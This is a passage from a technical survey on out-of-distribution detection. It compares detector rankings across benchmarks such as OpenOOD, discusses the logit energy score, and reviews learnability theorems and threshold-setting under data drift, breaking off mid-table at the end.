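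Everyday photographs may also be of little use as outliers when the training data are not photographs. Wu and colleagues tested this using KMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, as P and MNIST digits as the out-distribution. The ordinary logit energy had an AUROC of 0.896. Fine-tuning with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers raised it only to 0.914, whereas EMNIST, another set of handwritten characters, raised it to 0.998. Using altered KMNIST images instead gave 0.986 without any outside data. Choosing EMNIST required guessing that the foreign inputs would also be handwriting. Wu and colleagues expect the same difficulty in medical and industrial imaging, where the data look very different from public image collections and good outliers are scarce.

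## Why rankings of detectors change from one benchmark to the next

Papers that introduce a detector usually show it outperforming older methods on a handful of dataset pairs. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested whether such rankings hold when one group trains all the networks in the same way. They paired CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as in-distributions with seven out-datasets, leaving 16 pairs after they excluded those with many classes in common. Every network was a ResNet-34, a standard convolutional design, and in the main comparison no method could use outside images for training or tuning.

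They compared softmax confidence, the Mahalanobis distance, ODIN and POD. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature before computing softmax confidence, and usually also shifts the pixels slightly to raise the confidence. POD, their own method, computes the average squared distance between an image's features and those of 20 training images for each class, then uses the smallest average. The table shows on how many of the 16 pairs one method had the better AUROC.

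| Comparison | All training images | A tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats softmax confidence | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis beats softmax confidence | 14 | 7 |
| POD beats softmax confidence | 13 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 3 |
| POD beats ODIN | 12 | 3 |
| Mahalanobis beats POD | 12 | 6 |

No method beat another on all 16 pairs, and with a tenth of the training images four of the six majorities reversed.

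Tajwar and colleagues did not test the logit energy score, but their untuned version of ODIN is closely related to it. They set the temperature to 1,000 and left out the pixel shift. At such a high temperature, the largest of K class probabilities is approximately

(1/K) · (1 + (f_max − f_mean)/1000),

where f_max is the largest logit and f_mean the average logit. ODIN then ranks images by how far the largest logit exceeds the average. If the average is near zero, this is nearly the same as ranking by the largest logit, which is always within log K of the energy score.

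### Two toy datasets

Tajwar and colleagues constructed two small datasets in the plane to show that such ranking reversals do not depend on details of the code. On each dataset, they compared the softmax confidence of a linear classifier with a distance score, the negative of the distance to the nearest training point. Both approaches classified the held-out in-distribution points perfectly.

In the first dataset, the two known classes are tight clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the outside points cluster around (6.5, 6.5). A boundary halfway between the classes is about 5.7 units from each class centre and 17.7 from the centre of the outside points. A linear classifier becomes more confident with distance from its boundary, so it is more confident about every outside point than about any point from the known classes, and softmax confidence has an AUROC of 0. The distance score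 has an AUROC of 1 because the outside points are about 12 units from the nearest class.

In the second dataset, one class consists of nine points on a ring around (−5, −5) and six stray points near (−0.8, −0.8). The other class is a ring of 15 points around (8, 8). The outside points lie around the origin, closer to the boundary than any known point, so softmax confidence has an AUROC of 1. The distance score has an AUROC of only 0.325 because a held-out ring point can be farther from the training data than an outside point. Half of the points are held out of training, and neighbours on the smaller ring are 1.7 units apart, while the stray points are about 1.1 units from the origin.

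If the two logits of a two-class linear classifier always sum to zero, its energy score would have the same AUROCs as its softmax confidence, 0 and 1. The logits are then z and −z, and both scores rise with the absolute value of z, so they rank points identically.

The distance score is just as sensitive to how it is defined. On the second dataset, averaging the distances to each class's points and taking the smaller average raises the AUROC from 0.325 to 1. Averaging over both classes instead of taking the smaller average lowers it to 0, because the outside points lie between the classes. Tajwar and colleagues designed each dataset to make one kind of score fail, so the examples prove that reversals can happen, but the 16 image pairs are better evidence of how often they do.

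### Larger benchmarks

Tests with a single out-dataset can also make a detector look better than it is. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed OD-test, in which the designer fits a detector with images from P and one out-dataset, then tests it on a second out-dataset. They ran each method on 308 such combinations of datasets. A binary classifier separated P from the out-dataset it had trained on almost perfectly, but its average accuracy on the second out-dataset was 68%, where guessing gives 50%.

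ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%. These accuracies aren't comparable with AUROCs, because a method loses accuracy both when it ranks the new images badly and when the threshold chosen on one out-dataset is wrong for the next.

*OpenOOD v1.5* applied a common protocol to nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K and found that no method was best on every dataset. The protocol allows designers to tune their methods only on validation outliers whose classes do not appear in the test sets. In the benchmark's first version, the outliers available for training shared classes with the test outliers, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

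*OpenOOD v1.5* sorts the out-datasets for CIFAR into near and far by content. ImageNet-1K has too many classes for this, so its out-datasets are sorted by how well existing detectors perform on them. Detectors therefore score lower on ImageNet's near group partly because the group was chosen that way, and the label "near" doesn't explain the lower scores.

The benchmark also formally defines out-of-distribution data, requiring nearly all of Q's probability to lie where P has none. This would rule out the quadrant distribution. But the definition covers images and labels together, so images from P with new labels would also count as out-of-distribution. No detector that receives only the image could identify them.

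Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, used CLIP features to measure how far each out-dataset was from the training data. They sorted the datasets into near, middle and far groups and compared 22 scores. For each group, they reported every score that a statistical test could not distinguish from the best one.

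On VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, the energy score and the largest logit led most consistently on near datasets. The energy score was still among the leaders on the middle group, but on far datasets the leaders were scores based on the geometry of the features, such as an image's distance from the boundaries between classes. On a fine-tuned vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the leading scores instead mostly measured how poorly the main directions of variation in the training features could reproduce an image's features.

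### Where the logit energy score stands

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares the energy score with its main alternatives on the four OpenOOD benchmarks. The 2026 paper takes its figures for existing methods from *OpenOOD v1.5*. The table gives mean AUROCs over all the out-datasets in each benchmark. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
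|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.898 | 0.786 | 0.874 | 0.816 |
| Logit energy | 0.900 | 0.802 | 0.875 | 0.840 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.879 | 0.658 | 0.696 | 0.667 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.922 | 0.817 | 0.885 | 0.826 |
| ReAct | 0.893 | 0.805 | 0.881 | 0.872 |
| ASH | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.893 | 0.887 |
| FOLD-R | 0.923 | 0.822 | 0.891 | 0.880 |

The energy score beats softmax confidence and the plain Mahalanobis distance on all four benchmarks, but its lead over softmax confidence is only 0.001 to 0.002 on two of them. The nearest-neighbour score, which uses an image's distance from similar training images in feature space, beats the energy score on three benchmarks and loses to it on ImageNet-1K.

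The methods that do best on ImageNet build on the energy. ReAct caps unusually large features before computing it, and ASH sets many features to zero and rescales the rest. FOLD-R, the paper's own method, combines ReAct with a measure of how sharply the energy curves as the features change. ReAct and ASH beat the plain energy on the two ImageNet benchmarks but do worse than it on CIFAR-10, where ASH has the lowest AUROC in the table.

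Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, found the opposite for ASH. With CIFAR-10 as P and a ResNet-18, the same architecture as in the OpenOOD figures, they measured a mean AUROC of 0.960 for ASH, 0.942 for the energy and 0.913 for softmax confidence. Three of their six out-datasets are also in the OpenOOD benchmark. Their other three are iSUN and two versions of LSUN, while OpenOOD's are CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and MNIST. The two groups also trained their networks and tuned their methods separately, so the tables alone don't show how much of the difference in results comes from the different out-datasets.

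On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Hassan and colleagues report an FPR95 of 57.5% for the energy score, 64.8% for softmax confidence, 30.8% for ReAct and 22.8% for ASH. On these test sets, the plain energy score therefore does better than softmax confidence but much worse than ReAct and ASH, which modify the features first.

### Separating the causes

With CIFAR-10 as P, Hassan and colleagues give an FPR95 of 35.5% for the energy and 58.3% for softmax confidence. The order is reversed in OpenOOD, with 48.2% for the energy and 37.2% for softmax confidence. The networks and images differ, and so does the definition of FPR95, which counts accepted outside images in Hassan and colleagues' results and rejected images from P in OpenOOD's.

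These definitions can rank two scores differently even on identical data. In the earlier example, the two scores had an FPR95 of 50% and 30% under the first definition. The outside inputs that the first score accepts rank below 80% of P's inputs, while those that the second accepts rank below only 60%. To catch 95% of the outside inputs, as OpenOOD's definition requires, the first score therefore has to reject 20% of P's inputs and the second 40%. A score does worse under this definition if it ranks a few outside images very high, as the energy did on Textures.

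The ranking of two detectors can depend on which out-datasets are averaged and how they are weighted. With CIFAR-10 as P, Tajwar and colleagues found that ODIN beat softmax confidence on three of five out-datasets. But its mean AUROC was lower, at 0.867 against 0.878, because it did much worse on CelebA's faces. Without CelebA, ODIN has the higher mean, 0.915 against 0.912. As in the earlier reweighting of Textures, the networks and scores stay the same and only the average changes.

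The ranking of detectors can change with how far the outliers are from the in-distribution P. With CIFAR-100 as P, the Mahalanobis distance beat untuned ODIN by 0.881 to 0.812 on SVHN, the far dataset, but lost to it by 0.753 to 0.785 on CIFAR-10, the near one.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) goes further and takes its outside images from ImageNet's own validation set. On this benchmark, methods that reshape a network's activations or weights, such as ReAct and ASH, were the weakest group, and a variant of the Mahalanobis distance was best or nearly best on every network. In the OpenOOD results for ImageNet-1K, ASH beat the other existing methods listed above, and the plain Mahalanobis distance came last. The new benchmark also uses other networks, so the nearness of its outside images to ImageNet may not explain the whole reversal.

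Changing only the network can reverse the ranking of two detectors. In the ImageNet-1K tests of *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the Mahalanobis distance scored slightly higher than softmax confidence on a RegNet (AUROC 0.883 against 0.881) but much lower on a DenseNet (0.664 against 0.798). Shafaei and colleagues found that softmax confidence and ODIN worked better with VGG networks than with ResNets, although the ResNets classified images more accurately.

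*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) kept the architecture fixed and tested 21 detectors, including the energy, on 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different recipes. The mean AUROC over all detectors and eight out-datasets rose with classification accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original recipe (rank correlation 0.38). Above that, it fell very slightly as accuracy increased (rank correlation −0.08).

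The average hides larger differences between methods. ReAct lost a lot with the most accurate training recipes, while some other scores lost almost nothing. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the losses partly to techniques such as MixUp, which trains on blends of two images. These techniques narrow the range of the largest logits, so the logits of known and foreign images overlap more.

The ranking of detectors can change with the amount of training data. With CIFAR-10 as P and CelebA as the out-dataset, Tajwar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.760 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.676 for ODIN. With a tenth of the training images, the Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.659 and ODIN rose to 0.750. They attribute this drop to the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together and takes many images to estimate. POD, which doesn't need this matrix, went from 4 wins over the Mahalanobis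 distance to 10 when data were scarce. The smaller training set also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 96% to 82%, so the features changed too.

Tajwar and colleagues also tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance for each pair using images from the out-dataset. With CIFAR-100 as P and SVHN as the out-dataset, tuning raised ODIN's AUROC from 0.812 to 0.962 and that of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.881 to 0.943, which moved ODIN from second to first of the two. They chose the settings that gave the best result on the same pair, so the tuned figures show what each method can achieve when the designer already knows Q. The best pixel shift for this pair was ten times as large when they trained on a tenth of the data, and the best shift for either amount of data worked very poorly for the other.

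**Contaminated or resized images.** When *Fi-ImageNet-1k* compared 11 existing out-datasets before and after cleaning, FPR95 fell on all of them, from 22.6% to 12.2% on average. The drop ranged from 0.7 percentage points on a set of plants to 25.1 on the Species dataset. Some of the errors attributed to detectors were therefore caused by faults in the test sets. Because these faults affect some datasets much more than others, they can also change how detectors rank on average.

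Resizing may have affected Tajwar and colleagues' count of wins. They used resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, which account for six of the Mahalanobis distance's 12 wins over ODIN. On the other ten pairs, the Mahalanobis distance wins six and ODIN four. In the earlier comparison with the energy, the Mahalanobis distance did much better on resized LSUN images than on cropped ones.

### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

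In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) doubt that better benchmarks would settle the ranking. A classifier trained only on known classes is not trained to learn what distinguishes other inputs from them. Feature-based scores measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. Logit-based scores, in their account, measure uncertainty in the network's choice among known classes. An input from another distribution can still have familiar features and an obvious label.

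A network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) classified them with 95% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis distance separated them from dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network had learned features that distinguish cats from vehicles, and these features are almost the same for cats and dogs.

A detector may be unable to find the information it needs even when the features contain it. Li and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and kept only a few principal components (the main directions of variation) of the features. With the best number of components for each out-dataset, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they used images from the out-dataset to determine both the components and their number. The 32 components that helped most with one out-dataset made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist,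 a collection of plant and animal photographs.

Experiments tested both ways in which uncertainty about the label can mislead logit-based scores. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so uncertainty about their labels is reasonable. The scores separated these photographs from outside images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, networks were no more uncertain about the "striped" images in Textures than about ImageNet images, and detection was close to chance. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images, the logit-based scores accepted more than 60% of outside images on average across 14 networks.

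Li and colleagues include the energy among these scores and in the tests, but their description fits softmax confidence better. The energy also depends on how large the logits are, and a network can assign high probability to a label even when all its logits are small. The results still matter for the energy, because it will also misclassify an outside image as in-distribution if the image produces large logits.

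They found the same weakness in text. BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, reached 96.3% accuracy on the Multi-NLI dataset. The uncertainty-based scores had an FPR95 above 95% on the SNLI dataset and above 92% on QNLI, which is at or near chance. The SNLI result is harder to interpret because SNLI uses the same task and the same three labels, so there is arguably no reason to reject inputs that the model classifies correctly. QNLI is the clearer failure because its task is different, namely deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

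Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies. Adding an "unseen" class helped only when the training outliers resembled the test outliers. A network trained to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unseen class, classified bottles and cans as unseen but not hamsters and mice. Outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes but not MNIST digits. It also reduced classification accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%, because the network had been trained to give low-confidence predictions on unusual inputs.

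Larger networks reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. To estimate the best that any feature-based score could do, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and outside images. Even with a very large pretrained network, this classifier fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult out-dataset. A non-linear score might do better, so their claim that the shortfall is irreducible is too strong. In the Gaussian example, no linear score can distinguish the standard Gaussian from one with twice the spread, but distance from the origin has an AUROC of 0.8.

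They want detectors to estimate how probable it is that an input came from a different distribution. A more serious difficulty is that, by their own use of Bayes' rule, this probability depends on the density of Q, the distribution of outside inputs, so nobody can compute it without assuming something about Q.

Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which P is a Gaussian with mean 0 and Q is a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The designer models P as a Gaussian with the correct standard deviation and an adjustable mean. The correct mean, 0, gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the mean towards minus infinity makes the model of P terrible but raises the AUROC to 0.921, and Li and colleagues conclude that a good density model and a good detector are different things. But if Q has mean −2 instead, a short calculation shows that the distorted model's AUROC falls to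 0.079, while the correct model's stays at 0.855. A designer can therefore rely on the distortion only if they know which side of P the outside inputs will lie on.

### Rankings for a stated family of shifts

Because of this inconsistency, Tajwar and colleagues think the general problem is too broad, and they recommend looking for narrower settings in which methods perform consistently. A ranking that fails on images of digits can still be useful in an application where digits will never appear.

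Some rankings hold across several networks and training datasets. Hassan and colleagues tested two networks on each CIFAR dataset and four on ImageNet. In all eight cases, the energy had a better AUROC and a better FPR95 than softmax confidence, and SCALE, which reshapes the features before computing the energy, beat the plain energy. The cases share test datasets, so they are not eight independent confirmations, but the order doesn't depend on one network. These results are good evidence for preferring the energy to softmax confidence on outside images like the ones tested, but they provide much less evidence about nearer shifts. When Hassan and colleagues tested their own method on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, its advantage over SCALE was marginal.

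A stated family of out-distributions is useful only if one can tell in advance whether a new kind of input belongs to it. OpenOOD's near and far groups for ImageNet don't meet this requirement, because one has to run the detectors before sorting a dataset into them. The distances used by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier meet it, because they can be computed from sample images alone. They also depend on the training data, as they should, so SVHN is in the middle group for a network trained on CIFAR and in the far group for one trained on Tiny ImageNet.

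Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict which detectors would do well on a new network without using any outside images. They measured how tightly the training features of each class cluster and how well the class averages line up with the classifier's weights. From these measurements on VGG-13 networks, they learned a rule that shortlists about eight of the 22 scores, then applied it to ResNet-18 networks. They judged each shortlist by how far its best member fell short of the best of all 22 scores.

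The predicted shortlist's shortfall was 55% smaller than that of the best single detector used everywhere on near datasets, and 80% smaller on far ones. This comparison favours the shortlist, which has eight chances to contain a good detector, so a random shortlist of the same size is a fairer baseline. On the far datasets, the shortfalls were 0.50 for the predicted shortlist, 1.43 for a random one and 2.57 for the single detector, so roughly half of the gain came from having a list at all. A user must still pick one detector from the list. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned vision transformers, the predicted shortlists were about as good as random ones, so the rule seems to work only between closely related convolutional networks.

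## Which assumptions make a guarantee possible

Learning theory makes it possible to state a family of out-distributions precisely and to prove what a detector can achieve against it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a conference paper from 2022. They consider a family of pairs (P, Q) and an algorithm that receives n training examples from P and none from Q. Let H be the set of detectors the algorithm may choose from, such as all networks with a given architecture. Detection is learnable for the family if some algorithm satisfies

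mean of (error of the learned detector − lowest error in H) ≤ ε(n)

for every pair in the family, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The mean is over random training sets, and the same ε(n) has to work for every pair. A second definition replaces the error with the AUROC and requires the learned score to approach the highest AUROC that any available score reaches against Q.

Both definitions compare the algorithm with the best available detector, which may be poor. If no available score does better than 0.5 against some Q, an algorithm that reaches 0.5 meets the definition for that Q.

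### Why an unrestricted family fails

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable for the family of all pairs of an in-distribution P and an out-distribution Q, unless the detectors in H agree about which inputs to accept. Their proof needs only one input, x, that one detector in H accepts and another rejects. Suppose P and Q both always produce x. If a share w of the test inputs comes from Q, accepting x gives an error of w and rejecting it gives an error of 1 − w.

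Suppose w is 0.1 in one deployment and 0.9 in another. The best detector accepts x in the first and rejects it in the second, with an error of 0.1 in both. But the training data consist of copies of x in both cases, so the algorithm accepts x with the same probability a. Its expected errors are

0.1a + 0.9(1 − a) and 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a),

which add up to 1. At least one of them is 0.5 or more, which is 0.4 above the best possible error, and further copies of x do not help.

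The training data contain no information about w, so the expected error of a learned detector is a linear function of w. If detection is learnable, the lowest error in H must also be linear in w. In the example, the lowest error rises from 0 to 0.5 and then falls back to 0, so detection isn't learnable. The same is true for any overlapping P and Q if H contains a detector that makes no errors on P and another that makes none on Q.

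This argument depends on w being unknown. The AUROC doesn't involve w, but it has a similar problem. Let P produce x and x′ half the time each, let Q₁ always produce x, and let Q₂ always produce x′. A score that puts x lowest has an AUROC of 0.75 against Q₁ and 0.25 against Q₂, and a score that puts x′ lowest does the reverse. For any score the two AUROCs add up to 1, so no score can exceed 0.5 against both. The training data come only from P, so we can't tell from them which Q to prepare for.

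Proposition 1 shows that, for a given score, there is a Q on which it does badly. In this example, each Q has a score that works well, but no algorithm can find the right score from P alone. The example has only two out-distributions, so limiting Q to a short list is not enough to make detection learnable.

### Disjoint supports are not enough

Requiring P and Q to have disjoint supports excludes these examples, but Fang and colleagues show that learning can still fail. The VC dimension of H is the largest number of inputs that its detectors can accept and reject in every possible combination. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable for the family of all pairs with disjoint supports when this dimension is finite, some detector in H accepts infinitely many inputs, and every input has a detector in H that rejects it. Networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension.

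For fully connected networks, a suitable architecture exists exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for digital images. One algorithm that works accepts only the inputs that occurred in training. It never accepts an outside input, and the expected share of P's inputs that it rejects is less than M/n, where M is the number of possible inputs and n is the number of training examples. This guarantee has little practical value, because M has about 7,400 digits even for small colour images.

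Fang and colleagues describe this result as theoretical support for softmax confidence, its temperature-scaled version and the logit energy score. The theorem applies equally to all three, so it gives no reason to prefer the energy score. It also concerns whether some algorithm can find suitable network weights, and that algorithm need not be ordinary classifier training.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* distinguishes two kinds of learnability. Under uniform learnability, one sample size is enough for every pair in the family, given a target error and an acceptable probability of missing it. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm determines when to stop drawing training examples. It must eventually stop, but no single sample size has to be enough for all pairs.

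Garov and Chaudhuri prove that disjoint supports do not guarantee even non-uniform learnability. For every algorithm, there is a pair of in- and out-distributions with disjoint supports on which the expected error is at least w(1 − w), where w is the fraction of test inputs that come from the out-distribution Q, although a perfect detector for that pair exists. If half the test inputs come from Q, the expected error is at least 0.25.

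The proof starts with an in-distribution P that is uniform between 0 and 1. Another in-distribution in the family is almost the same but skips a very short interval, and its out-distribution Q always produces the same point in that interval. If the interval is short enough, the training data will almost always look the same for both in-distributions. An algorithm that accepts most points between 0 and 1 will therefore accept the point from Q for some choice of the interval. An algorithm that rejects most points will reject most inputs from the uniform P.

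This example also disproves a conjecture that Fang and colleagues published in 2022. They proposed that detection is learnable if H is simple enough for ordinary supervised learning and if, for every pair, one detector in H does nearly as well as possible on both P and Q. In the example, a perfect detector accepts everything between 0 and 1 except one point, and the set of all such detectors has a VC dimension of only 1.

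The two papers also differ in setting. Fang and colleagues include the task of classifying inputs into the known classes, treat w as unknown and study how the choice of H matters. Garov and Chaudhuri consider only acceptance and rejection, allow any set of accepted inputs, and concentrate on families where each pair has a perfect detector. They take w as known. This doesn't affect learnability in such families, but it can when supports overlap, because in the one-input example an algorithm given w could determine whether to accept x.

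### Families for which learning succeeds

Fang and colleagues also show that if the inputs are bounded and the family contains finitely many in-distributions, detection is learnable in terms of error exactly when a compatibility condition holds. The condition is that, for each in-distribution P, a single detector in H must come arbitrarily close to the lowest error on P and on every out-distribution Q that the family pairs with P. With enough data, the algorithm can identify P and choose a detector for it. The number of out-distributions may be infinite, but the condition already assumes that one detector works against all those paired with P.

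Another result assumes that P and Q together fill a known region of finite volume. An equal mixture of the two must have a density between 1/b and b throughout the region, for some constant b. Any part of the region that P leaves empty must therefore belong to Q, so data from P provide information about Q. If H also contains a perfect detector for every pair and is not too complex, detection is learnable.

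Garov and Chaudhuri use a geometric assumption instead. They assume that every input from Q is more than τ away from every input that P can produce, that no two inputs from P are more than R apart, and that the designer knows τ and R. The algorithm accepts an input if it lies within τ of at least one training input.

This detector never accepts an input from Q, because the training inputs all come from P. It can only make errors by rejecting inputs from P. To bound these errors, divide a region containing the support of P into cubes with sides of τ/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. The diagonal of each cube is τ, so one training input in a cube is enough for the algorithm to accept the whole cube. The number of cubes is at most about

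M = (2R√d/τ)^d.

Let ε be the share of P's inputs that the designer is willing to reject. Cubes with a probability below ε/M under P have a total probability of at most ε, so the proof can ignore them. Each remaining cube is still empty after n training inputs with probability at most

(1 − ε/M)^n ≤ exp(−εn/M).

There are at most M such cubes, so the probability that any of them is empty is at most M·exp(−εn/M). If n = (M/ε)·ln(M/η), this bound equals η. Then, with probability at least 1 − η, the detector accepts no inputs from Q and rejects at most a fraction ε of inputs from P. The same n works for every pair in the family, so detection is uniformly learnable.

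In the plane, with R = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = η = 0.05, there are 800 cubes and n is about 155,000. In ten dimensions, the same R and τ give about 10¹⁸ cubes. The bound is for the worst case, and real images may occupy a region with far fewer effective dimensions. Without a limit on R, detection is only non-uniformly learnable.

The detector in this proof uses the distance to the nearest training input, so the theorem supports a nearest-neighbour score more directly than an energy score. A different assumption supports a density score. Suppose that the supports are disjoint but may come arbitrarily close, and that the density of P changes gradually:

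|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ C·|x − y|^γ,

with known constants C and γ. The density of P is zero at every input from Q, so it can be at most C·r^γ within a distance r of such an input. P therefore rarely produces inputs very close to Q's. The algorithm counts the training inputs in each small cube and accepts the cubes with enough of them, which amounts to applying a threshold to a simple density estimate. This detection problem is uniformly learnable if P's support has a known maximum diameter, and non-uniformly learnable otherwise.

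The guarantee doesn't transfer to neural density models. The simple estimate is zero in any cube without training inputs, but a neural model extrapolates and can assign high density there, as Glow did for images of house numbers.

An assumption about the shape of P's support can also help. If the support is convex, the designer can accept every point in the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest convex set that contains them. This makes detection non-uniformly learnable if P also has a density and the supports are disjoint. Without a density, this rule can fail in two or more dimensions. For example, P might put nearly all its probability on a circle, and the convex hull of a finite sample touches the circle at only finitely many points.

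### Gaussian classes

Morteza and Li also prove a guarantee for the Gaussian score that they proposed in place of the logit energy. It requires P to consist of k equally likely Gaussian classes with means μ₁, …, μ_k and the same covariance. The score is the logarithm of

G(x) = Σ exp(−d(x, μ_i)²/2),

where d is the Mahalanobis distance. For their guarantee, they also assume that Q is a single Gaussian with mean μ_out and the same covariance as the classes.

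Let s_i be half the Mahalanobis distance between μ_i and μ_out. The guarantee is

mean of G under Q ≤ Σ [Q(d(x, μ_out) ≥ s_i) + exp(−s_i²/2)].

An outside input within s_i of μ_out is at least s_i from μ_i, so it adds at most exp(−s_i²/2) to term i. An input farther than s_i from μ_out adds at most 1, and the first part of the bound is the probability of drawing one. Both parts go to zero as μ_out moves away from the class means.

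Morteza and Li also prove that the mean of G under P exceeds its mean under Q by at most Σ s_i, so the advantage disappears as the distances shrink to zero.

These bounds concern mean scores and don't guarantee a good AUROC. Suppose P has two classes on a line, with means 1 and −1 and variance 1, and Q is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. All the assumptions hold, but scoring inputs by the exact density of P gives an AUROC of only 0.36, because that density is highest at 0 and Q's inputs cluster around 0 more tightly than P's. Moving the class means to 4 and −4 raises the AUROC to about 0.99.

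In simulations by Morteza and Li, FPR95 fell as the distance between P and Q grew, and rose with the number of dimensions and classes. They attribute the effect of the number of classes to the difference between the mean scores. In their simulation, however, going from 10 to 100 classes changes this difference by only about one part in a billion, too little to account for a visible rise in FPR95.

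With one class and a distance of 10 between the means, a normal approximation gives the density score an AUROC above 0.999 in 100 dimensions, about 0.98 in 512 and about 0.93 in 1,000. The AUROC falls because the squared distance from the class mean varies more in higher dimensions, which makes the shift harder to detect. A likelihood ratio that used the mean of Q would have an AUROC of almost exactly 1 in all three cases. The density is therefore not the best score, even when the Gaussian assumptions hold and the score works well.

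Some of the assumptions matter more than others:

- **Equal class frequencies.** If the classes are not equally common, weighting each term by its class frequency restores the match with the density.
- **Gaussian classes with one covariance.** If this fails, the score may rank inputs differently from their density, and the bound no longer describes the behaviour of the density.
- **The same covariance for Q.** With one class, this assumption prevents the exact density from doing worse than chance. Without it, Q can be a narrow Gaussian around the class mean, as in the earlier example with an AUROC of 0.2.
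- **A single Gaussian for Q.** If Q has several clusters, one of them can lie on a class mean even when the overall mean of Q is far away.
- **Scores computed from the Gaussian distances.** An ordinary classifier's logits need not match these distances, as in the earlier linear example.

When the Gaussians describe a network's features, the guarantee also applies only to features.

### Setting a threshold without labels

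A detector that ranks inputs well still needs a suitable threshold. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) set thresholds on training data so that detectors would reject 10% of in-distribution inputs. Averaged over 96 combinations of networks and datasets, the detectors rejected 19.4%, because the test inputs had drifted away from the training data. Resetting the threshold using unlabelled inputs that arrive after deployment could correct for this drift, but some of those inputs may come from Q.

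Balachandran proves that no such method can always tell drift from contamination. Let the tail be the 10% of P's inputs with the lowest scores. In one possible world, no outside inputs arrive, but P has drifted so that 5% of its inputs are extra draws from the tail. In another, P has not changed, but 5% of incoming inputs are from outside, and their scores have the same distribution as the tail's.

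The unlabelled scores have the same distribution in both worlds. A method that uses only these scores and the old training data must therefore choose its threshold the same way in both, however many inputs it receives.

In the first world, the share of inputs in the tail is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.145. To reject no more than 10% of legitimate inputs, the detector can reject at most 0.10/0.145, or 69%, of the tail. In the second world, all the outside inputs have tail scores, so the same threshold catches at most 69% of them. If δ is the allowed share of false alarms and w is the share of outside inputs, the general limit is

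δ / (w + δ(1 − w)).

For δ = 10%, the limit is 92% when w is 1% and 53% when w is 10%. A designer with labels in the second world could reject the whole tail, catching every outside input with exactly 10% false alarms.

In the second world, ninety per cent of P's inputs score higher than every outside input, and the rest score higher than a random outside input half the time, so the AUROC is 0.95. The only difficulty is choosing the threshold, and better ranking wouldn't remove the uncertainty about it. The diagonal distribution R in the Gaussian example has the opposite problem. The threshold is easy to set, but the density score has the same distribution under P and R, so no threshold can separate them.

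A known upper limit on the share of outside inputs makes it possible to guarantee that a threshold rejects no more than a certain share of legitimate inputs, without any assumption about how outside inputs score. Suppose the designer knows that at most 5% of incoming inputs are from outside and rejects the lowest-scoring 9.5% of all inputs. Even if every rejected input were legitimate, the threshold would reject at most 0.095/0.95, or 10%, of the legitimate inputs. In practice the designer also needs a margin for sampling error.

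Balachandran also gives a method that estimates the share of outside inputs from the unlabelled scores. Its guarantee requires drift to raise the estimate by at least as much as normal-looking outside inputs lower it, and unlabelled data can't confirm that this holds. In 1,695 tests with drift, the method's false-alarm rate averaged 4.2%, against a limit of 10%. In the median test, it caught 67% as many outside inputs as a threshold set with labels.

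### What each assumption provides

If the designer knows P and Q exactly, the likelihood ratio p/q is the best score. If the designer knows only that Q is one of m known distributions, they can still get a weaker guarantee by running a likelihood-ratio test for each one at a false-alarm rate of δ/m and rejecting an input if any test rejects it. The total false-alarm rate is then at most δ, and against each listed Q, the detector catches at least as many inputs as the best test with a false-alarm rate of δ/m. With five possible Qs and a total limit of 5%, each test gets 1%.

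The table compares the main assumptions. Training data can provide evidence about P, but evidence about Q must come from outside inputs or knowledge of the application.

| Assumption | What it guarantees | Can a practitioner check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports and a known density of P | The density has an AUROC of 1, and rejecting inputs with zero density makes no errors. | No. A finite sample can't distinguish zero probability from a very small one, and nobody knows the exact density of real images. |
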